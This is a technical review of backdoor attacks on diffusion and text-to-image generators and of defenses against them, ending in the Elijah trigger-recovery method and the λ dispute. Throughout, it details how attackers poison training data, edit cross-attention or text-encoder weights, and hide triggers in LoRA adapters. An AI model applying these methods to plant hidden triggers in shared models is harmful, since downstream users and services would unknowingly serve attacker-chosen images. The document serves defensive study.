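# Detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion and text-to-image models

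## How diffusion image generators work and how backdoors are planted in them

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing that noise in many small steps. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion use a written prompt to steer this process so that the image matches the words. Training one of these systems from scratch costs more than most people and companies can afford, so they download a finished model, or an add-on for one, from sharing sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai.

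A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, which makes it produce an output the attacker chose in advance, the target. The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where a small colored patch in a photograph could force a wrong label. In an image generator, the trigger can be in the starting noise (a noise trigger) or the prompt (a text trigger). The methods for detecting a backdoor and removing it without degrading the images depend on which part of the generator the attacker changed and what traces the change leaves.

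### Adding noise and taking it away

Training starts from real images and ruins them. The forward process takes a clean image x_0 and mixes in noise over T timesteps, often 1,000, until nothing of the picture remains. Each step shrinks the image values slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, meaning random values from a bell curve, drawn separately for every pixel. Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, so all the steps up to any timestep t collapse into one formula:

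x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

Here ε is a sample of standard Gaussian noise, with mean zero and variance one. The number ᾱ_t comes from a fixed schedule and falls from nearly 1 at the start to nearly 0 at timestep T. When ᾱ_t is 0.25, for example, the noisy image is 0.5 times the original plus 0.87 times the noise.

The denoising network, written ε_θ, receives the noisy image x_t and the timestep t and predicts ε, the noise in the mixture. Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, show how the training goal reduces to picking an image, a timestep and a noise sample at random, mixing the image and noise at the level set by the timestep, and adjusting the weights to shrink the squared difference between ε and ε_θ(x_t, t). The network outputs only the predicted noise, but rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of the clean image: (x_t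 − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ) / √ᾱ_t.

A sampler is the procedure that turns these predictions into an image. It draws x_T from pure noise, runs the network, removes part of the predicted noise to get x_{T−1}, and repeats this down to timestep 0. The sampler of the original method, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic models), visits every timestep and adds a little fresh noise each time. A faster sampler, DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), estimates the clean image at each step and then adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise. This lets it skip timesteps, though doing so somewhat reduces image quality. Samplers are ordinary code with no trained weights, so users swap them freely, and some backdoors stop working when the sampler changes.

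### How the prompt steers the image

*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion. An autoencoder compresses the image into a much smaller array, called the latent. Noising and denoising happen entirely on latents, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels in a single pass. The equations stay the same, with the latent in place of the image.

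The prompt enters through the text encoder, which in Stable Diffusion is a pre-trained network called CLIP. It splits the prompt into at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into vectors, written c. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network then connect these vectors to places in the image. Every place in the image supplies a query Q. Every token supplies a key K = W_K·c and a value V = W_V·c, where W_K and W_V are learned matrices. The layer computes

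Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ scores how well each place matches each token, softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each place receives the weighted average of the token values. Plotting one token's weights over the image gives an attention map. *A-STAR* (2023) shows such maps for the words "cat" and "bird", and each word's weight falls on the part of the picture where that animal stands. Several detectors of text triggers read these maps.

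Guidance strengthens the prompt's influence on the image. At each step, the sampler runs the network once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, then amplifies the difference between the two predictions. The final prediction is ε_θ(∅) + s·(ε_θ(c) − ε_θ(∅)), where ε_θ(c) is the prediction with the prompt, ε_θ(∅) is the prediction with the empty prompt, and s is a number the user sets, usually well above 1.

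The denoising network in the original Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the latent and then expands it. *Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) describes two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, which instead use transformers with separate sets of weights for text tokens and image tokens. Most backdoor research has studied the U-Net versions, so there is little evidence about newer generators.

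### Noise triggers

A clean generator starts from noise with mean zero. A noise-trigger attack adds a pattern r to that noise, which moves the mean to r. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced the first attack of this kind, BadDiffusion. In one of its demonstrations, the trigger is a pair of eyeglasses and the target is a picture of a cat. The backdoored model generates a new face each time it starts from plain noise, but it generates the cat when the eyeglasses are added to the noise.

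The attacker gets this result by training the network on a second, corrupted noising process alongside the normal one. The corrupted process begins at the target instead of a real image, and it ends at noise plus trigger instead of noise alone. A denoising network learns to run whatever noising process it trains on in reverse, so this one also learns a path from triggered noise back to the target. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, a paper on defense, showed that three published attacks fit a common formula:

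x_t = a·x_0 + b·ε + c(t)·r

In this formula, x_0 is the target. The coefficient a sets how much of the target remains at timestep t, and b sets how much noise has been added. Both follow from the model's normal schedule, so a defender knows them. The coefficient c(t) sets how much of the trigger has been added. The attacker chooses it in secret, but it must be 0 at timestep 0, where only the target exists, and 1 at timestep T, where the noise contains the full trigger.

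| Attack | a (target) | b (noise) | c(t) (trigger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | √ᾱ_t | √(1−ᾱ_t) | 1−√ᾱ_t |
| TrojDiff | √ᾱ_t | √(1−ᾱ_t), times a factor γ | √(1−ᾱ_t) |
| VillanDiffusion | the model's own schedule | the model's own schedule | the attacker's choice, rising from 0 to 1 |

In BadDiffusion, a and c(t) add up to one, so the trigger grows by exactly as much as the target fades. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023), published soon afterwards, increases the trigger in step with the noise, so the trigger appears earlier. Where ᾱ_t is 0.25, BadDiffusion has mixed in half of the trigger and TrojDiff 87 percent of it. TrojDiff also weakens the noise by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, to keep the sum of noise and trigger within the normal range of values. The trigger can be a whole picture blended faintly into the noise, such as the Hello Kitty image used in the paper, or a small patch,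 such as a white square in one corner.

All three attacks shift the noise's mean and carry that shift through the denoising steps. Several defenses try to recover this distribution shift. The attacks differ in what the network outputs. BadDiffusion trains the network to predict the noise plus a multiple of the trigger, so an unmodified DDPM sampler removes both and drifts toward the target. TrojDiff trains the network to predict the noise alone, and a special sampling procedure supplied by the attacker removes the trigger. In either case, a victim who runs the standard sampler on clean noise notices nothing, but the TrojDiff attacker has to control the sampling code at the moment of attack, which is a demanding requirement.

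In *VillanDiffusion*, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) objected to this assumption. They also found that their earlier attack, BadDiffusion, fails with DDIM and other samplers that follow a deterministic equation, because that equation gives the learned term half the weight it has in stochastic samplers. VillanDiffusion adjusts the trigger term to the type of sampler, so the attack works with common samplers unmodified.

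An attacker needs little corrupted data or extra training to plant these backdoors. Chou and colleagues needed to corrupt only about 5 percent of the training data for BadDiffusion, and could fine-tune a clean model for a few rounds. Mo and colleagues varied the share of corrupted data and found that the attacks stopped working below 2 percent. Chen and colleagues reported success rates above 98 percent when the target was a class of images from outside the training data, with almost no loss of quality on clean noise.

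### Text triggers

Backdoors triggered by the prompt differ mainly in which part of the model the attacker changes, so a defender who inspects the wrong part will miss them.

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) changed only the text encoder. Their trigger can be a single character, such as a Cyrillic "o" that readers cannot tell from a Latin one. When the trigger appears in a prompt about boats on a lake, the altered encoder produces the vectors for a different prompt, and the unchanged denoising network generates a picture of the singer Rick Astley. One version of the attack replaces the whole meaning of the prompt, while another changes only one attribute of the picture. Planting one backdoor took under two minutes. In *TWIST*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) also attacked the text encoder, by rewriting the weights of one layer directly, without any training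 data. They also applied the method to the encoder of FLUX.1, one of the few tests on a newer generator.

BadT2I, described in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023), leaves the text encoder clean and fine-tunes the denoising network. During training, a frozen copy of the original network serves as a reference to keep the altered network close to normal on ordinary prompts. As few as 2,000 training iterations were enough to plant the backdoor. VillanDiffusion also has a version with text triggers that leaves the text encoder unchanged.

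*EvilEdit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) changes only the matrices W_K and W_V in the cross-attention layers, about 2.2 percent of the model's parameters. Instead of training the model, it directly calculates new matrices that map the trigger phrase to the target's keys and values, which takes about a second. In the paper's example, the trigger is "beautiful cat" and the target is a gun. The calculation preserves the normal effect of "beautiful" and "cat" when either word appears alone. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also alters cross-attention, but its trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed phrase.

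Another family of attacks uses personalization methods, which teach a model a new concept, such as a user's dog, from a handful of pictures. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, used these methods to tie a trigger to a target with very few examples. They found that triggers that introduce a new token worked better and were harder to notice than triggers made of tokens the model already has.

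The last family of attacks leaves the downloaded base model unchanged and hides the backdoor in an add-on file. Many users load small files called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which hold a compact set of weight changes for a particular style or subject. *When LoRA Betrays* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MasqLoRA, an attack that plants a backdoor in such an adapter. With the adapter loaded, "car" gives a car and "cool car" gives a cat. Training an ordinary adapter on poisoned examples produced the target only 5.4 percent of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the encoder represents the two prompts so similarly that a small adapter cannot easily learn very different responses to them. Once the researchers trained the encoder's vector for the trigger to match the target's vector, success rose to 99.8 percent. A scan of the base model would not reveal this backdoor, which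 is present only when the user loads the adapter.

### Who plants the backdoor, and who sets it off

These papers use nearly the same threat model, the set of assumptions about what each side can do. An attacker trains or edits a model, then publishes it for others to download or delivers it to a customer who outsourced the training. The attacker knows the model completely but does not know what the victim will do with it. The victim looks at some sample images, perhaps computes a quality score, and accepts the model if it performs as promised. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker can pass off the model as an official release by publishing it under a look-alike account name. If the victim runs a public service on the model, every customer of that service is exposed to the backdoor.

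Someone still has to supply the trigger. An attacker who is also a customer of the service can type it, for instance to get pornographic images past a filter. An innocent user can type a trigger such as "beautiful cat" by chance. Struppek and colleagues note that tools offering to improve a user's prompt could also insert a trigger character. Noise triggers are harder to supply because image software normally generates the starting noise itself. The attacker needs access to that input, or an application such as inpainting, in which the user supplies an image for the model to complete.

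Mo and colleagues nevertheless defended against noise triggers only, arguing that human inspection or a cleaned-up text encoder easily deals with text triggers. That seems too optimistic. A human inspector would not flag a trigger as ordinary as "beautiful cat", and BadT2I and EvilEdit leave the text encoder clean, so cleaning it would not remove their backdoors.

A defender's options depend on their access to the model. Someone who has downloaded the model has white-box access, meaning they have its weights and can observe its internal activity. A customer of a hosted service has black-box access and sees only inputs and outputs. Defenders can look for a backdoor in the model itself (model-level detection) or for a trigger in a particular prompt or noise sample (input-level detection).

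This literature documents no case of a backdoored image generator in public use. BadDiffusion, RickRolling, EvilEdit, MasqLoRA and the other attacks are laboratory demonstrations. The closest report comes from Li and colleagues, who mention that other researchers flagged a Hugging Face model with more than 33,000 downloads in a month as very likely backdoored. Li and colleagues do not describe the model as an image generator.

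The lack of known cases is not very reassuring, because hardly anyone is looking for them. According to Lyu and colleagues, sharing platforms generally have no dedicated check for backdoors in adapters, although some popular adapters on Civitai have been downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times. Li and colleagues counted 114,700 downloads for the most popular text encoder there. An attack is plausible and takes few resources, but there are no known victims. Backdoors can also serve legitimate purposes, and Zhai and colleagues note that model owners can plant one as a watermark to prove ownership.

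### What the attacker can make the model draw

An attacker on a classifier picks one label from a fixed list. An attacker on an image generator can pick almost anything, and researchers sort the possibilities into five types:

- A fixed image. The model returns the same picture whatever else the input contains, like the cat in BadDiffusion.
- A patch. The image follows the prompt, but a small block of pixels of the attacker's choosing appears in it. BadT2I has a version that does this.
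- A replaced object. In another version of BadT2I, a triggered prompt for a dog sitting in an overturned umbrella gives a cat in the umbrella.
- An added object. Everything the prompt asked for is there, plus something it did not mention, such as a flag on a boat. The attribute version of RickRolling can add objects in this way.
- A style. The content stays and the look changes. Li and colleagues made prompts for a cartoon come out as impressionist paintings.

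A fixed image is the easiest of these targets to notice because the outputs repeat. A changed style or an extra object leaves most of the picture as the user wanted it, and every output is different. TrojDiff can also target a whole class of images, so even a noise trigger can produce a different picture each time. Any defense that looks for suspiciously similar outputs has to account for this variation.

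### How researchers keep score

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target. This is easy to check when the target is a fixed image, and researchers often also report the mean squared error, which is the average squared pixel difference from the target. When the target is an object or style, another AI model usually judges whether it appears in the picture. Struppek and colleagues doubted that a single success rate could describe such an attack, and measured shifts in the encoder's vectors instead.

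Reported figures for EvilEdit give some reason for the doubt. Wang and colleagues reported success of up to 100 percent for their own attack. Lyu and colleagues reran it and got 98.3 percent, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Li and colleagues got an average of 12.75 percent over five targets, using an image classifier as the judge and triggers that included single everyday words such as "dog". An ASR means little unless the paper also reports the trigger, the target and the judge.

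FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures general image quality. A standard vision network turns a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones into feature vectors, and FID compares the means and covariances of the two sets. A lower score is better. In tests by Li and colleagues, clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 23.80, the same model with EvilEdit scored 23.86, and with RickRolling it scored 24.83. Only the personalization attack scored much worse, at 28.49. A victim who checks a download by its FID would probably accept the EvilEdit and RickRolling models. In work on removal, researchers also use FID to measure how much a repair has damaged the model's normal images.

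The CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity, often multiplied by 100. On clean prompts, it shows whether the model still follows instructions. Lyu and colleagues measured 33.12 for plain Stable Diffusion 1.5, 32.36 with a harmless adapter and 31.42 with the backdoored adapter, a gap few users would notice.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates triggered inputs from clean ones. The detector gives every input a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. AUROC averages over every possible alarm threshold, but an operator has to pick one. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still wrongly flag 1 percent of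 clean prompts. If one prompt in 10,000 carries a trigger, that means about a hundred false alarms for each triggered prompt.

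## Why defenses that search for a target label fail on image generators

A backdoored classifier's target must be one of its labels, so a defender can check the labels one at a time. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a test that became the standard template for later defenses. Almost every step of the test depends on the list of labels, and a diffusion model has no such list.

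### How Neural Cleanse works

Making a classifier mistake a dog for a truck normally requires changing much of the picture. In a backdoored classifier, a small patch is enough, and the same patch works on dogs, frogs and ships. Neural Cleanse therefore measures, for each label, the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label to images of all other classes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) divides the procedure into three steps.

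Take CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 color photographs with ten labels. In the first step, the defender picks one label, say "truck", and gathers clean images that belong to the others. The classifier's weights stay fixed. The defender adjusts a pattern Δ, which holds colors, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how strongly the pattern covers it. The stamped image is

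x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

and the defender uses gradient descent to find the m and Δ that minimize

cross-entropy(f(x′), truck) + λ·‖m‖₁

Here f(x′) is the classifier's list of probabilities for the ten labels. Cross-entropy falls as the probability of "truck" rises. The term ‖m‖₁, the L1 norm, adds up the mask's values, so it roughly counts the pixels that the pattern covers. The weight λ sets how much a small pattern matters compared with a reliable one.

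In the second step, the defender repeats the search for the other nine labels. Ten labels mean ten searches and ten patterns.

The third step compares the sizes, or norms, of the patterns. Suppose the ten norms are 20, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 115. Their median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. A label's anomaly index is its norm's distance from the median divided by this median distance, ignoring a fixed scaling constant. The label with norm 20 gets an index of 8, and no other label gets more than 1.5. The usual cutoff is 2, according to *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), so the defender concludes that the label with norm 20 is the attacker's target and that its pattern approximates the trigger.

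The test has weaknesses even on classifiers. It takes more computation as the number of labels grows, and *SoK* (2023), an evaluation of triggers in image classification, warns that the test can become infeasible when there are many. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack* reports that on a classifier with several triggers and several target labels, Neural Cleanse flagged two of the targets, missed a third, and recovered patterns that looked nothing like the real triggers.

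The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes STS, a classifier defense that needs only one search, however many labels there are, instead of a separate search for each. STS looks for a single pattern that makes the classifier's predictions alike for all images, whichever label it predicts. But it does this by comparing lists of class probabilities, which a diffusion model does not produce.

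### What a diffusion model does not provide

The most obvious problem is that image generators have no short list of possible targets to search. A 32×32 color image has 3,072 values, one for each of three colors in 1,024 pixels, and each value has 256 possible levels. An attacker who wants a fixed image can therefore choose among 256^3072 images, a number with about 7,400 digits, which is far too many to search one by one. Most generators make much larger images, and a target such as an added flag or an impressionist style does not correspond to any single image.

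Comparing trigger sizes also fails. In the example above, a norm of 20 was suspicious only because the other nine were near 100. A defender who recovers one pattern from an image generator has no patterns for other labels to compare it with. For this reason, *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), the first defense designed for diffusion models, concludes that comparing trigger sizes across labels can hardly work.

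These defenses search for a trigger using cross-entropy, which needs class probabilities and a chosen label, but the denoising network outputs an array of predicted noise. A defender could instead try to minimize the squared difference between the generated image and the attacker's target image, but would have to know the target first. They would also have to trace the effect of each change in the candidate trigger through every step of the sampler, which can mean 1,000 runs of the network. Mo and colleagues add that the network behaves differently at each timestep and that the defender does not know the formula the attacker used to mix in the trigger, so the defender cannot simply write down the attacker's training loss and solve it for the trigger.

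A defender who finds a candidate trigger anyway still has to confirm it. On a classifier, some defenses do this by measuring the trigger's attack success rate (ASR). They stamp the pattern on clean images, count how many labels flip, and declare the model backdoored if the share is above a threshold such as 90 percent. An and colleagues note that this check is impossible when the target is unknown. Papers on diffusion backdoors can report an ASR because the researchers planted the target themselves.

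Image generators also differ from classifiers in their input. Neural Cleanse starts from photographs, and other classifier defenses check for features that don't belong in a photograph, such as unusual frequencies. Image generation starts from random noise, which has no objects to misclassify and no natural texture for a patch to disturb. When the trigger is text, the input is a prompt, and a defender cannot change a word by a tiny amount the way gradient descent changes a pixel.

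A defender can search for a noise trigger without a collection of clean images, because clean starting noise follows a known distribution and anyone can draw as much of it as they like. Several later defenses use this.

### Early attempts on GANs

Researchers had to deal with the lack of a target label before most of them worked on diffusion models. In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) planted backdoors in generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that turns a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. In their main tests, the trigger was one particular list of numbers and the target was a cartoon of a devil's face.

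They first generated a million images from each model and looked for the one closest to the target, an image of a devil. For most of the backdoored models, that image was about as far from the target as the closest image from a clean model. They used a simple calculation to show why random search is so unlikely to find the target. If the input has 128 numbers and the target appears only when all of them are positive, a random input produces it with probability 2^−128.

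Gradient descent did much better. In one backdoored CIFAR-10 model, it found an input whose output was within a squared distance of 0.0024 of the devil, compared with 263 in a clean model. However, Rawat and colleagues had given the search the devil's face to aim for, and they acknowledged that a real defender would need some assumption about the target. On the GANs, the search failed against one of their attacks, which placed the backdoor in extra neurons alongside the original ones. It got no closer than a squared distance of 362. Inspecting the weights exposed that attack in the small models, because the added neurons left large blocks of zeros.

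The paper contains early versions of ideas later applied to diffusion models, including looking for neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, pruning neurons, and retraining the model on its own normal behavior to remove any other behavior. In a preliminary test on models of handwritten digits, removing half of the activations in one layer spoiled the target for three of four attacks and changed normal images only slightly. Rawat and colleagues found no single defense that caught every attack and recommended combining several defenses.

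### Neuron pruning on diffusion models

When Chou and colleagues introduced BadDiffusion, they tried defending against it with adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which does not search label by label. In a backdoored classifier, small, carefully chosen changes to the weights make the model predict the target label even when the input has no trigger. The neurons most sensitive to these changes probably carry the backdoor, so ANP prunes them.

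Chou and colleagues used the idea for detection, altering the weights of backdoored diffusion models to see whether they would generate the target without the trigger. They first had to change how the method scaled these alterations, because the original scaling made the gradients explode. Even then, the results were erratic. In one test, on a model with half of its training data corrupted, the mean squared error between the recovered image and the true target fell to 0.013 in the third round of optimization, then jumped to 0.106 in the fourth and stayed there. With the learning rate doubled, the error never fell below 0.07. In another run, the recovered image turned plain black.

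A defender could not have used even the good result. Chou and colleagues identified the third round as the best by comparing each image with the true target. A defender who did not know the target would have no reason to stop there. Chou and colleagues called ANP an unstable way to detect backdoors in diffusion models.

Pruning has done little better as a repair. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) studies diffusion models that protect a classifier, for instance by cleaning up its input images. The researchers gave ANP the full clean dataset, which is generous to the defender. At one learning rate, pruning cut the attack's success below 20 percent only after accuracy on clean images had fallen below 25 percent. At a higher rate, the attack almost disappeared, but clean accuracy dropped to around 10 percent. The researchers attribute this to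 the backdoor and normal denoising sharing the same neurons, so that pruning one damages the other. The result doesn't rule out more selective pruning, since it comes from one attack and Rawat and colleagues had more success with GANs.

### Clipping at each step

Chou and colleagues found their other defense, clipping, by accident. The model represents the pixels of a real image as values between −1 and 1. At each timestep, the sampler estimates the clean image, and clipping moves any estimated value outside that range to the nearest limit before the sampler continues. It requires no label, target or retraining.

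Clipping worked fairly well against BadDiffusion with the original DDPM sampler. In one test, the trigger was a grey box, the target was a picture of a hat, and 20 percent of the training data was corrupted. Clipping raised the mean squared error between the triggered images and the hat from 0.00001 to 0.109, while FID barely changed, from 8.89 to 8.90. Some trace of the hat remained, since the triggered images had a structural similarity to it of 0.28 with clipping, compared with 0.03 for a clean model, where 1 means identical. Chou and colleagues suggested that clipping weakens the trigger's influence and returns the sampler to its normal path, but they did not work out the mechanism, and they warned that a more advanced attack might get around it.

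In VillanDiffusion, their next attack, Chou and colleagues applied clipping to a range of faster samplers, again on CIFAR-10. Only the original DDPM sampler kept its image quality. With the others, clipping damaged normal images, raising FID sharply, and most still produced the backdoor target. They describe clipping the noisy intermediate image itself, which may explain part of the damage, since about a third of the values in standard Gaussian noise lie outside −1 to 1 anyway.

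*Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) later tested ANP and clipping against a newer attack with less visible triggers and found them totally ineffective. Simple fine-tuning on clean images did not remove that backdoor either. Clipping had worked without labels, but only against one attack and with one sampler.

### What to look for instead

Later defenses replace the label with some other trace of the backdoor. Many of them combine two or more approaches, but their designers disagree about which trace an attacker cannot avoid leaving. There are six main answers:

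- Recover the trigger from the model. An and colleagues, Mo and colleagues and *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) hold that a noise trigger cannot work without its distribution shift, which should therefore reveal it.
- Judge inputs and outputs. On this view, triggered noise must differ statistically from clean noise, or the images must give the backdoor away by repeating themselves or departing from the prompt.
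- Read internal activity. A few trigger words have to override the rest of the prompt, which should show up as unusual attention maps or unusually active neurons.
- Watch the denoising process. An image that the backdoor forces on the model should take shape along a different path, or at a different pace, from one that follows the prompt.
- Rewrite every prompt. A text trigger depends on particular characters or words, so a paraphrase should break it and still give an honest user the picture they asked for.
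- Repair the weights. The backdoor must depend on some weights more than normal generation does, and *Diff-Cleanse* (2024), for example, uses a recovered trigger to find and prune them.

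## How Elijah recovers a noise trigger from the shift it causes

When a sampler starts from noise containing a trigger, it has to remove the trigger before the image is finished. In the BadDiffusion demonstration, for example, the starting noise contains eyeglasses but the final picture of the cat does not. An unmodified sampler removes only a multiple of the network's output at each step, so that output must contain some of the trigger. Elijah, the defense by An and colleagues, uses this fact to search for triggers. It looks for a pattern that, when added to random noise, shifts the network's output in the direction of that same pattern.

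### Why the shift is worth looking for

An attacker can backdoor a classifier just by adding altered, mislabeled pictures to its training data. An and colleagues point out that an attacker who targets the starting noise must also build the shift into the noising process that the network learns to reverse. All three noise attacks published at the time do this. The backdoor seems to depend on the shift, since An and colleagues report that the attack failed when they tried to suppress the shift.

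The shift also lets a defender search for the trigger without a target label or any knowledge of what the attacker wants to generate, because the eyeglasses have to disappear whether the target is a cat, a hat or a cartoon mouse. The search cannot find text triggers, because they leave the starting noise unchanged.

### From the general condition to a one-step search

An and colleagues write M for the network and τ for the candidate trigger, to distinguish it from the real one, r. They compare clean and triggered inputs at the same timestep t and assume that the two differ, on average, by λ_t·τ. The shift thus always has the shape of the trigger, and only its strength, λ_t, changes from step to step. They justify this assumption by the results it gives and do not prove it. If M returned the slightly less noisy image directly, a real trigger would have to satisfy

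E[M(x_t + λ_t·τ, t)] − E[M(x_t, t)] = λ_{t−1}·τ

where x_t is a clean input and E is the average over many noise samples. The left side measures how far the average output moves when the defender adds the pattern. The right side is the shift that should remain after one step of denoising.

Most diffusion networks instead return the predicted noise, which averages to zero on clean inputs, so the second term disappears. The λ on the right also changes meaning, although An and colleagues keep the same symbol. It now measures how much of the trigger is in the network's output, rather than how much remains in the image (nearly all of it after one step).

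A defender could test this condition at every timestep, but the intermediate ones are expensive. Nobody knows the distribution of x_t there in advance, so the defender would have to run the sampler from timestep T down to t to get samples. At timestep T, clean inputs are standard Gaussian noise by definition, and triggered inputs contain the whole trigger, so λ_T is 1. A pattern that satisfies the condition everywhere must also satisfy it at T. Elijah therefore uses only the first denoising step and minimizes

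Loss(τ) = ‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λ·τ‖

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and λ is a single constant.

The search starts by setting τ to random values between 0 and 1. For models that make 32×32 images, it draws 100 noise samples, adds τ to each, runs the network once on each sum and averages the outputs. It then adjusts τ by gradient descent to bring that average closer to λ·τ, and repeats with new noise, usually 100 times. Each output is mostly predicted noise, and averaging 100 of them reduces the noise in each value to about a tenth of its original size. For 256×256 images, GPU memory limited the batch to 20 samples, which leaves more than a fifth of the noise.

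Suppose the real trigger raises one pixel by 1 and λ is 0.5. If the candidate τ is the real trigger, the backdoored model's average output at that pixel is 0.5, which equals λ·τ, so the loss there is zero. If the candidate raises a different pixel, the model hasn't learned to remove anything there, so we shouldn't expect its output there to match λ·τ.

An all-zero pattern also gives a loss of about zero in both clean and backdoored models, because adding it causes no shift. Elijah's loss has no term to rule this out. The search just starts away from zero and stops after a set number of updates. A small loss is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor on its own, so Elijah detects backdoors from the images that the recovered pattern produces.

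### Where the 0.5 comes from

An and colleagues set λ to 0.5 after testing values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on a subset of models and keeping the one that gave the best detection. Later researchers have proposed an explanation for why 0.5 works, but they disagree about whether it is right for every attack.

The explanation requires one more quantity from the noise schedule. At each noising step, the image values shrink by a factor √α_t, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to timestep t. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, which introduces a defense called PureDiffusion, derives λ by assuming that each denoising step removes exactly as much of the trigger as the matching noising step added. For BadDiffusion, this gives

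λ_t = (1 − √α_t) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

In the standard DDPM schedule, α_T is 0.98 and ᾱ_T is almost 0. The square root of 0.98 is about 0.98995, so the first factor is 0.01005. The second factor is almost exactly 1 and the denominator is 0.02, so the result is 0.5025, or about 0.50.

The last noising step adds about 1 percent of the trigger, so the first denoising step has to remove about 1 percent. The sampler multiplies the network's output by about 0.02 before subtracting it, so the output has to contain about half of the trigger.

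This expression is also the exact multiple of the trigger that Chou and colleagues trained BadDiffusion's network to output along with the noise. So for BadDiffusion, at least, 0.5 is the multiple the network learned to produce at timestep T. The value falls as denoising proceeds, to about 0.43 when ᾱ_t is 0.25 and nearly zero close to the finished image. The trigger is therefore strongest in the network's output at the first step, which is a reason to use that step.

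The formula contains neither the trigger nor the target, so one constant should work for every trigger planted by the same attack. PureDiffusion tested this by planting backdoors and measuring how much of each known trigger appeared in the network's output over time. The curves had nearly the same shape for different pairs of triggers and targets. The paper concludes that this similarity is why Elijah can work with a value that An and colleagues found by trial.

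Mo and colleagues see Elijah's 0.5 as a compromise that may fail in difficult cases, since they put the right coefficient at 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. The value of 1 appears to be a mistake. Their own formula for BadDiffusion, √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t), is equivalent to PureDiffusion's, because 1 − α_t equals (1 − √α_t)(1 + √α_t), and it also gives 0.50 at timestep T. It would approach 1 only if α_t approached 0, which does not happen in the standard schedule. The cumulative ᾱ_t does approach 0, so they may have got 1 by accidentally using ᾱ_t in the denominator.

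Mo and colleagues' objection is stronger for TrojDiff, because Chen and colleagues trained the network to predict only the noise and left their special sampler to remove the trigger. The argument that the network must output the trigger therefore doesn't apply to this attack. A network that has learned this objective perfectly outputs zero on average for triggered noise, so the right λ is 0, as Mo and colleagues say.

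PureDiffusion's formula for TrojDiff gives a different answer:

λ_t = k_t · (1 − γ) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 − α_t)

Here k_t is the amount of trigger that TrojDiff adds at each noising step, about 0.01 at timestep T, and γ is the factor by which the attack weakens the noise. Chen and colleagues used a γ of 0.6 for the blended Hello Kitty trigger, which gives a λ of about 0.20 relative to the full picture. But the noise contains the picture at only 40 percent strength, and Elijah's τ represents this weaker shift, so λ relative to τ is again about 0.50. The derivation assumes that the network's output removes the trigger, as in BadDiffusion. The training procedure Chen and colleagues published does not match this assumption, so the value of zero has better support.

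VillanDiffusion complicates the dispute in a way that neither side discusses. Deterministic samplers give the learned term half weight, so Chou and colleagues doubled the trigger term in the network's output to compensate. If the trigger grows in the same way as in BadDiffusion, a model backdoored for deterministic samplers should have a λ of about 1.

| Attack | λ at timestep T implied by the attack's training objective | PureDiffusion's formula | Mo and colleagues |
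|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 as stated, 0.50 from their formula |
| TrojDiff | 0 | 0.50 of the shift in the noise | 0 |
| VillanDiffusion, stochastic sampler | 0.50 | 0.50 | depends on the attacker's choices |
| VillanDiffusion, deterministic sampler | 1.0 | 0.50 | depends on the attacker's choices |

The values for VillanDiffusion assume the DDPM noise schedule and BadDiffusion's way of adding the trigger.

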